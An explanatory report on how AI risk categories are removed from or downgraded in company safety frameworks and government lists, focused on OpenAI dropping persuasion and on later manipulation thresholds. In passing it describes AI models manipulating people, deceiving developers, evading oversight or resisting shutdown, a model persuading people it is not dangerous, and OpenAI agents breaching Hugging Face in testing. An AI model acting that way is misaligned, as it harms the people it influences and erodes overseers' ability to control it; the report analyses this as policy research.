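# Removal and downgrading of AI risk categories from official and company risk lists

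## What does it mean to remove an AI risk from a list?

A *risk list* is any document in which a government, standards body or AI company names the AI risks it means to measure, manage or regulate. It can be a company policy, a statute or the remit of a public institute. Since early 2025, the owners of several lists have begun to remove or weaken entries. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk. The White House has directed a federal agency to strike misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI guidance, and the drafters of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI moved discrimination from the compulsory part of a draft to the optional part. *Removal* means taking a risk off a list, which ends the duties that came with the listing. *Downgrading* means keeping the risk on the list with weaker duties. A risk has *recognition* as long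 as at least one body still names it and that naming has consequences.

Persuasion is the clearest example of what listing a risk changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated persuasion at four levels. A Low model could write something about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A Medium model matched typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", with dramatic effects on elections, and a Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI committed to deploy only models that rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that still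 rated Critical.

On 15 April 2025 the company replaced this with a second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has no levels for persuasion. OpenAI still prohibits the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and addresses political manipulation in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. But the company is no longer obliged to hold a model back because of its measured persuasive ability, and the framework no longer commits it to measuring that ability before a release.

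### Four kinds of list, and what a listing triggers

A developer's *safety framework* is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The second version of OpenAI's framework defines a *Tracked Category* as a capability that the company measures for each covered deployment, including every frontier model it plans to release. Results from automated tests go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends what to do. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also promises to publish its evaluations for each Tracked Category with each major deployment. The categories have *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that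 reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt development if it has not yet specified which safeguards would be adequate.

The duties differ even among Tracked Categories. A High rating in cybersecurity requires protection against malicious users and, in large-scale internal use, against the model departing from its instructions. A High rating in AI self-improvement requires only security controls.

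OpenAI has since applied these rules to cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused work on Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and from the same day required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. A large increase in persuasive ability could not trigger the same steps, because there is no threshold for persuasion.

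A framework is still a company's promise about its own conduct, and the company can rewrite it. OpenAI was revising its framework even while it applied the cyber threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI had partly foreseen this, writing in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

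Voluntary government guidance is less strict. The main American example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, issued in January 2023. NIST (2023) set out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, security and fairness "with harmful bias managed", and actions for organisations that want to pursue them. Organisations choose which parts to use, if any, and NIST left the threshold values to human judgment.

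A deletion from such a document can matter because NIST guidance sometimes becomes mandatory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives two precedents: a NIST catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal contractors must now implement, and guidance on supply-chain security that particular procurements require. Both concern security, so they don't show that the AI RMF's passages on bias would have become mandatory too.

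Voluntary arrangements also influence which risks officials examine. Under a US executive order of June 2026, companies may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, and agencies are to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking ability. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. On his reading, the order would not cover a model with a similar jump in some other dangerous ability.

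In binding law, listing a risk creates a legal duty. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a category of *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The fine for failing to do so can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, lists the specific risks they must examine. Changing the Act itself takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which is slower than posting a new version of a company policy.

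The last kind of list consists of the mandates of public institutes and the declarations of international summits. A mandate governs what work an institute staffs and funds. Declarations are not binding, but they can lead to promises, as when sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks.

An institute can remove a risk from its list when it changes its name, but its programme of work is the better evidence of whether it did. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which began with about 200 industry partners, dropped "Safety" from its title in late May 2026 "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The consortium would now concentrate on innovation and adoption while continuing some of its earlier work. Yet NIST later announced plans for a task group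 in the same consortium on monitoring and containing AI agents, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported.

### The forms that removal takes

The simplest form of removal is to delete the entry, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Whatever remains of the subject moves to documents that have different rules and change on their own timetable. For example, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and found that a single heading for failures that originate with the model had replaced "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" in the document's short list of sources of risk.

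An organization can also demote a risk to a weaker tier. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a *Research Category*, which covers capabilities that the company studies but sets no thresholds for. OpenAI justified this on grounds other than the size of the harm, arguing that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

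Sometimes a risk comes off a list because the list's owner raises the bar for severity and the risk no longer meets it. OpenAI now admits a Tracked Category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (not achievable with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. The bar for severity was already similar in the 2023 version, where a footnote defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals". The new version kept the dollar figure and changed "many individuals" to "thousands of people". The larger change was in how OpenAI used the definition, which had described the document's focus and became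 an explicit test that each category must pass to be included.

A government can narrow the mandate of the institution that tests AI without changing any published list. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Postponement keeps the wording of a listing but delays the duties attached to it. The EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI began as a European Commission proposal in November 2025. The proposal would move obligations for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. Companies can still use the list to prepare, but the people the rules would protect have no claim under them until they apply.

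Finally, a risk may stay on the list by name but have no threshold at which anyone must act. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction as Critical for autonomy, and a model that remained at that level after safeguards could not be developed further. By 2025 "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" was a Research Category, and OpenAI's potential response was to convert it to a Tracked Category. This is strictly a demotion like the nuclear one, but it is treated separately here because the name remains on the list. A reader who checks only whether self-replication appears in the framework will find it, and may not see that OpenAI would have to write a threshold before one could bind it.

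### Why one removal need not end recognition

A risk removed from one list can remain on another. Three months after OpenAI deleted persuasion, the final EU code named *harmful manipulation*, the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour at scale, among the risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI signed the code. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. OpenAI's document also kept parts of the persuasion category. In 2023 the category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). The 2025 version includes social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy and deception in its definition of undermining safeguards, though both definitions belong to Research Categories.

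So the risk remained on other official and company lists after OpenAI deleted it from its own. Those lists are not full substitutes, because the EU code covers models on the European market and Google DeepMind's thresholds cover only Google DeepMind's models. Organizations can also borrow criteria from one another, so a criterion that excludes a risk from one list can exclude it from the next. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its five criteria drew in part on a framework from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

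### Pressures and dates

Political pressure on a list comes from officeholders or parties who object to what naming a risk implies. In its 2024 platform, quoted by The National, the Republican Party accused President Biden's AI order of imposing "radical left-wing ideas", for example. Commercial pressure comes from the cost of the duties a listing brings, or from fear that rivals without those duties will get ahead. Evidential pressure arises when tests, incidents or better accounts of how harm would happen change the estimate of the risk.

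The table includes additions and enforcement as well as removals, because a risk that leaves one list has often entered another. The last entry is a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems that NIST (2026) opened for comment in November. The administration calls AI "super intelligence" in that draft and in other recent federal documents.

| Date | List | Risk | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Dec 2023 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; autonomy | OpenAI lists all four, each with four levels |
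| 20 Jan 2025 | Biden executive order on AI | Safety, security and trustworthiness of AI | President Trump revokes the order |
| 11 Feb 2025 | Paris summit declaration | AI risks in general | The US and UK decline to sign |
| 14 Feb 2025 | UK institute mandate | Bias, freedom of speech | Government excludes both from the focus of the renamed AI Security Institute |
| 11 Mar 2025 | EU code, third draft | Large-scale discrimination | Drafters move it to the optional list |
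| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Persuasion | OpenAI deletes the category |
| 15 Apr 2025 | Same | Nuclear and radiological | OpenAI demotes them to a Research Category |
| 15 Apr 2025 | Same | Model autonomy | OpenAI splits it: self-improvement stays tracked, the rest moves to research |
| 3 June 2025 | US institute mandate | AI safety | AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
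| 10 July 2025 | EU code, final text | Harmful manipulation and three others | Signatories must assess all four |
| 23 July 2025 | AI RMF | Misinformation, diversity, climate change | White House directs NIST to delete the references |
| 22 Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind safety framework | Harmful manipulation | Company adds a threshold |
| 19 Nov 2025 | EU AI Act | High-risk uses | Commission proposes later start dates |
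| Late May 2026 | NIST consortium | AI safety | "Safety" leaves the name, as The National reported |
| June 2026 | US order on pre-release testing | Cyber capability | Order sets up voluntary access of up to 30 days, as CyberScoop reported |
| 7 Aug 2026 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Cyber | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 Aug 2026 | Same | All categories | OpenAI announces a rewrite, as Axios reported |
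| 1 Sept 2026 | Same | Cyber | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 29 Oct 2026 | OpenAI Model Spec | Sources of risk | OpenAI regroups them, as thezvi found |
| By early Nov 2026 | US institute mandate | None named | MeriTalk gives the name of NIST's centre as Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| 9 Nov 2026 | NIST draft taxonomy | Attacks on AI agents | NIST opens the draft for comment until 18 December |

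## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk?

OpenAI explained its April 2025 removal of persuasion in a single paragraph. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework deals only with risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that its other policies would cover its own part. This explanation is thin for a reversal, because OpenAI had put persuasion on the list sixteen months earlier under almost the same definition of catastrophe.

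### How the 2023 framework scored persuasion

In the beta version, OpenAI defined persuasive ability by the human effort that a model could replace. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes work, such as talking to voters one at a time or polishing a podcast. A model that matches this work can produce more of it at almost no cost. At most levels, OpenAI was therefore as concerned about volume as about skill. It thought a model rated Low would have negligible impact because bad articles are already plentiful. A model rated Medium would be like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce, useful to biased journalists, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scammers.

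A model at the Critical level could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI called this a superhuman threat and a potential weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy.

OpenAI planned to give each model two scores in every category. Testers would first give a pre-mitigation score to versions without safeguards, including versions OpenAI had fine-tuned for the relevant misuse, because a test understates the risk if it fails to draw out a model's full ability, a task researchers call *elicitation*. They would then test the model again with the safeguards in place. This post-mitigation score determined what OpenAI could do with the model, and a high score in one category was enough to trigger the limits. A high persuasion score could therefore prevent a model's release even if the model was harmless in biology.

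*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, lists GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 among the models for which the company had published results. OpenAI released all three, so if it kept to its own rule, none of them scored above Medium for persuasion with safeguards on. It also wrote in version 2 that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the tracked areas. There is therefore no sign that the persuasion category had ever delayed a product, but dropping it removed a limit that OpenAI might have reached later.

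OpenAI called its risk-level thresholds speculative, and testers could not derive a pass mark from a phrase such as "country-wide change agent".

### What replaced the category

OpenAI gave several reasons for rewriting the framework, none specific to persuasion. It expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon and wanted to plan safeguards in advance. It was also releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace. Version 2 therefore relies on automated tests. When the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, the company adds slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour.

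Persuasion doesn't fit this routine well, because the most direct way to find out whether a model can change people's minds is to have it talk to many people, which takes time and money. OpenAI has not given this as a reason for removing the category, though in the announcement it did describe the Tracked Categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

OpenAI now addresses persuasion through the Model Spec, its usage rules and investigations of misuse. These help against people who misuse a model whose abilities are already known, but they do not measure how persuasive a new model is.

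OpenAI has continued this work. Its *Safety* news page lists a report of 8 October 2026 on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI. Later that month, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and made human agency one of its five values. CNA reported that the revised text says models should help users make their own decisions, and thezvi found the red-line principles unchanged. But CNA also reported that OpenAI admitted its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants a model to do and, unlike a capability threshold, does not tie a release to what the model can do.

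For society-level solutions, OpenAI pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that develops standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. Provenance records can help a reader recognise a synthetic photograph, but they do much less about a chatbot that argues well, since its users already know they are talking to a machine.

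### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI did not publish how it assessed persuasion against its five criteria for tracked risks, so its reasoning has to be inferred from the criteria's definitions. A risk must meet all five to be tracked.

A risk is *plausible* if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm, with frontier AI as the enabler. Persuasion probably meets this criterion, because OpenAI itself sketched such pathways in 2023, through elections and the control of governments, and did not retract them in 2025. The criterion requires only a pathway that somebody can identify, and many wars and financial crises have followed from political decisions. Persuasion can therefore qualify even if, as a sceptic could object, a swayed election is still several steps away from mass death or economic ruin and nobody at OpenAI had spelled out those steps.

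An outcome counts as *net new* only if it could not have been achieved with the tools of about 2021 at that scale, by that actor or at that cost. Propaganda and fraud are old, so using AI to run an influence campaign is not enough to qualify. But a campaign could qualify on cost, and the 2023 definition of persuasion depended on persuasion being cheap. In 2021 a rich state could hire thousands of skilled canvassers, but a small group of extremists could not. A model at the High level might give that group the same reach. Persuasion at the Critical level is superhuman by definition, so it was unavailable in 2021 at any price.

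The *measurable* criterion is harder to meet. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A researcher can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts a volunteer's stated opinion. To estimate the effect on a national election from that result, the researcher has to assume how many voters would talk to the model, how long the shift would last and how rival campaigns would respond. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before deployment.

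The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a fair objection to keeping it as a Tracked Category, but it does not explain why OpenAI deleted it. OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". If measurement had been the only problem, persuasion would have belonged in that group.

OpenAI's own explanation rests mainly on whether the harm is *severe*. The sentence that excludes persuasion has a footnote to the definition of severe harm, which covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A model could decide an election, which is roughly what OpenAI feared from the High level, without causing any deaths or measurable financial loss by the next day. On this reading, OpenAI excluded persuasion because the harms it chose to count do not include harm to democracy itself.

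The argument is weaker for the Critical level, because somebody who used a model to control a nation-state could easily cause damage above the financial bar. In 2023, when its bar for severity was nearly the same, OpenAI also described its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. By 2025 it must have changed its mind about what strong persuasion can do, how likely models are to reach that level, or which document should deal with it. The framework contains no evidence for either of the first two changes.

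Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*. Influence campaigns usually work slowly, which gives journalists time to expose them and platforms time to remove the accounts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that this was the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion. He agreed that it is reasonable to leave out harms that society can deal with after they start, but he disputed that persuasion is one of them, because people influenced by a very persuasive system may no longer want to stop it. He thought that this would begin well below the Critical level, and that a Critical model could presumably convince people that it was not Critical.

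His argument is about future models, and he gave no example of this happening so far. But he identifies a real gap in the criterion, which works only if the people who would apply the remedy are unaffected by the harm. Mass persuasion, unlike a cyberattack, may affect them.

OpenAI applied its criteria more generously to AI self-improvement, which it kept as a Tracked Category on the grounds that the risk is "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable", with severely harmful consequences that are hard to predict. Much the same description would fit Critical persuasion. Nobody can say exactly how a rapid acceleration of AI research would kill thousands of people either, but OpenAI did not exclude self-improvement for that reason.

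The criteria therefore support a narrower change than the one OpenAI made. They give good grounds to stop tracking persuasion as strong as that of an op-ed or an ordinary scam, but the grounds are debatable for persuasion as strong as a national campaigner's. For a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, the only criterion that is clearly hard to meet is measurability, and OpenAI had a tier for risks that are hard to measure.

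### Why nuclear risk kept a tier

Nuclear and radiological threats failed the criteria in the same revision, but OpenAI made them a Research Category. For each Research Category, OpenAI takes on the modest duties of working out in more detail how the harm would occur, improving the tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. It also reviews the evidence periodically and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether to recommend a change to the framework. If the nuclear risk grows, OpenAI may heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

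OpenAI says it continues to study the persuasive and "relational" capabilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. But the framework does not commit the company to sending the results to the Safety Advisory Group or publishing them. Persuasion could return to the list because OpenAI has a general commitment to review its Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information. However, the framework assigns nobody to argue for restoring persuasion, so the case would have to come from outside it.

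The definition of a Research Category makes persuasion's omission harder to understand. It covers capabilities that miss the criteria but "nonetheless have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm". "Contribute" is a low bar, and OpenAI evidently thinks persuasion can meet it in at least one way, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering in the course of something like a cyberattack. OpenAI probably left persuasion out because it thought its other policies were enough. But OpenAI also trains models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and tests whether they do, and it still kept nuclear risk on the research list, so having safeguards elsewhere cannot be a sufficient reason for leaving a risk out.

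### What critics and supporters said

Thezvi considered the nuclear demotion sensible prioritisation but objected strongly to the treatment of persuasion. The inclusion of persuasion was one of the things he had liked best about the first version, since similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He agreed that society has to respond to milder forms of AI persuasion and that other teams at OpenAI could deal with them. But he did not believe any such response could cope with a Critical model, even if governments knew about it in advance.

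He also connected the deletion to two other changes. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified, but version 2 no longer has that heading. Now a danger has to become known before OpenAI revises the framework to include it. OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its operations. Thezvi conceded that they triggered nothing, but he had used them to judge how far a model was from the dangerous levels. This matters particularly for persuasion, because a series of published Medium ratings gives outsiders some idea of whether the next model is likely to be High, and OpenAI stopped publishing those ratings when it removed the category.

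Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI and founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against AI-manipulated content, told Fortune that the downgrade was a mistake given "the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. The framework does let OpenAI respond to competition by adjusting its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, under conditions that include announcing the change and remaining more protective than the rival. But this clause concerns the Tracked Categories and is not evidence about why persuasion left the list. The persuasion category also apparently never blocked a release, which counts somewhat against Etzioni's suspicion.

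The anonymous researcher in the same article found it reasonable for OpenAI to address disinformation and other malicious persuasion through its terms of service. This is the best practical argument for the change, because the harm from an influence operation depends heavily on who runs it and how many people it reaches, and a company can't observe either before release. But the argument only covers misuse by customers, since terms of service do not constrain a model that manipulates people without a customer asking it to.

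The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the rewrite for reasons unrelated to persuasion. It credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and with giving prominence to the danger that a misaligned model might cause harm while the company is using it internally. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. If that is right, tracking a risk guaranteed less than it appeared to, so removing persuasion from the tracked list mattered less.

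### The partial return of May 2026

Persuasion returned to an OpenAI risk list thirteen months later under the name "harmful manipulation". On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices met new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risks because the EU code requires companies to assess it. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. This definition covers much of what the company had feared in 2023 from a model rated High for persuasion.

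OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks it lists (cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), but does neither for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area", and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

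The word "nascency" is odd, since OpenAI had already published four levels of persuasion, with a rationale for each, in December 2023. The exploratory state of the work is not a full explanation either. OpenAI published its tiers for loss of control even though it says that all but those on self-improvement are also exploratory. It could have done the same for manipulation by adapting its old persuasion levels.

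| Risk | Beta (Dec 2023) | Version 2 (Apr 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Four levels | Tracked, two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical | Four levels | Tracked, two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Four levels, shared with biological and chemical | Research Category | Listed with biological and chemical; threat models still in development |
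| Autonomy, loss of control | Four levels | Self-improvement tracked, the rest in research | Three tiers, exploratory except on self-improvement |
| Persuasion, harmful manipulation | Four levels | No category | Listed, no tiers |

OpenAI uses the tiers to decide whether to release a model. Before deployment, it tests whether the model has reached a new tier, and it reviews the tiers for each risk when judging whether the remaining danger is acceptable. If the danger is too great, the company withholds the model until it has added safeguards. This rule formally covers manipulation as well, but nobody has described how persuasive a model would have to be for OpenAI to withhold it.

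Even so, the legal document sets a far lower threshold for severe harm than version 2 does. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least a hundred times as high. OpenAI says the two frameworks differ because they serve different purposes and may define catastrophic risk differently. A manipulation campaign that set off a deadly riot or a bank run could meet the legal document's threshold but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's.

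OpenAI would also find it harder to delete the entry quietly. It must assess the new framework at least once a year, present material changes to a board committee, and publish them with its justification within 30 days. By comparison, thezvi found the change log in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework incomplete and warned readers not to rely on it, although it does record the removal of persuasion.

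OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says its internal practices in some cases go beyond what the law requires. But the framework doesn't cover persuasion, which OpenAI assesses to a limited extent under the document it wrote for regulators.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI had a chance to resolve this mismatch when it announced another revision of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. It was responding to the early findings on Astra and to its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It gave no date for the new text.

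The plans concern control over models during training and internal use. OpenAI had tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended automated monitoring, which took roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. It wanted the revised framework to bring such safeguards together across training and deployment. The announcement does not mention persuasion. It mentions deception as a behaviour that OpenAI wants to train out of its models, but it discusses only models that mislead their developers, not the public.

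OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision by mid-November. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 framework. Its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November include the new Model Spec and several reports on individual models, but no new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from research to public release and is organised around sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and protection against misuse. Version 2 is therefore the latest available text of the framework, and its categories still do not include persuasion.

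There is some doubt about who would do the work if the category returned. In 2023 OpenAI gave the testing and forecasting to a dedicated Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

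## Did other AI companies drop the same risks?

No other large developer appears to have deleted persuasion as OpenAI did, but most had never listed it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's deletion, and set a threshold for it. Two well-known changes at other companies were to promises about conduct, not to risk categories. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its promise to pause development.

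### What each company lists

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The larger companies' risk lists overlap heavily on weapons and cyber attacks and differ most on persuasion.

In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments, saying it did not yet understand the capability well enough.

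xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became more specific over time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described its policy in terms of two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) named harmful manipulation as one of three dual-use capabilities that the company assesses, alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

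Meta's February 2025 framework lists only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks the same month, and neither framework has a category for persuasion. The table is based on these versions, and later revisions may differ.

| Company and text | Risks named | Thresholds | Persuasion or manipulation | Main changes since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
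| Google DeepMind, v3.1 (Apr 2026) | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Yes | Exploratory threshold | Added manipulation; dropped autonomy as a separate domain |
| Anthropic, v3.0 (Feb 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by models; automated research | Yes | None | Weakened the pledge to pause |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card (Apr 2026) | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; loss of control | Pass marks on some tests in its 2025 policy | Assessed | Names manipulation separately |
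| Meta (Feb 2025) | Cyber; chemical and biological weapons | Yes | None | First framework |
| Microsoft (Feb 2025) | CBRN; cyber; autonomy | Yes | None | First framework |
| Amazon (Feb 2025) | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | Yes | None | First framework |
| OpenAI, version 2 (Apr 2025) | Biological and chemical; cyber; self-improvement | Yes | Deleted | Moved nuclear risk and most of autonomy to research |

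A company with "None" in the fourth column may still have a duty to assess manipulation. All the companies in the table except Meta signed at least the safety chapter of the EU code, which requires them to assess manipulation. Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate framework for regulators, while Google apparently kept everything in one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI.

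### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google added manipulation to its list in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, on 22 September 2025. The first version, of May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a critical capability level for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through their interactions with it, and if additional harm "at severe scale" can reasonably be expected. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

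A model that reaches Google's critical level for manipulation needs a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google's internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release. Google also recommends security that can stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing the model. Version 3.1 raised this security standard, so Google's precautions for manipulation have become stricter since it listed the risk.

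Flynn, King and Dragan said in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the addition put into practice Google's research on how generative AI manipulates people. They cited no incident or sudden jump in ability. A company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that Google was still tracking the capability and had developed a new set of tests.

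Google and OpenAI agree on much about manipulation. Google describes research on severe harm from it as "nascent", the same word OpenAI later used, and thinks the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. But Google used this reasoning to decide how much security a manipulative model needs, and concluded that very costly measures were not justified, whereas OpenAI's criteria treat slow, remediable harm as a reason not to track a risk at all. The two companies sell similar products and had much the same public research available, yet they moved in opposite directions within five months. The evidence did not settle the question for them, so they may have had other motives, which a later section examines.

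Google's manipulation threshold is weaker than its place on the list suggests. The company labels it exploratory and says it may change substantially. In April 2026 Google introduced lower "tracked" levels to catch significant harm before it becomes severe, but only for CBRN threats and models that could evade oversight, not for manipulation. The GovAI post also criticises Google for not explaining where significant CBRN harm ends and severe harm begins. The manipulation threshold depends on the word "severe" too.

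When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model adds little risk. A competitor that stops restraining persuasive models could therefore make it easier for Google to release one.

As of late July 2026, version 3.1 was the latest edition on Google DeepMind's website.

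### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) contains the first results against the new threshold. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards arguing for or against a position. Google compared changes in the participants' stated opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition.

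Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. The newer model used manipulative techniques more often, but Google found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models changed minds. A study of this size could miss a modest difference. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold, but did not state alongside the results what score would have triggered an alert.

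*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the larger follow-up, reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. They marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either exchanging at least five rounds of messages with the model or reading cards.

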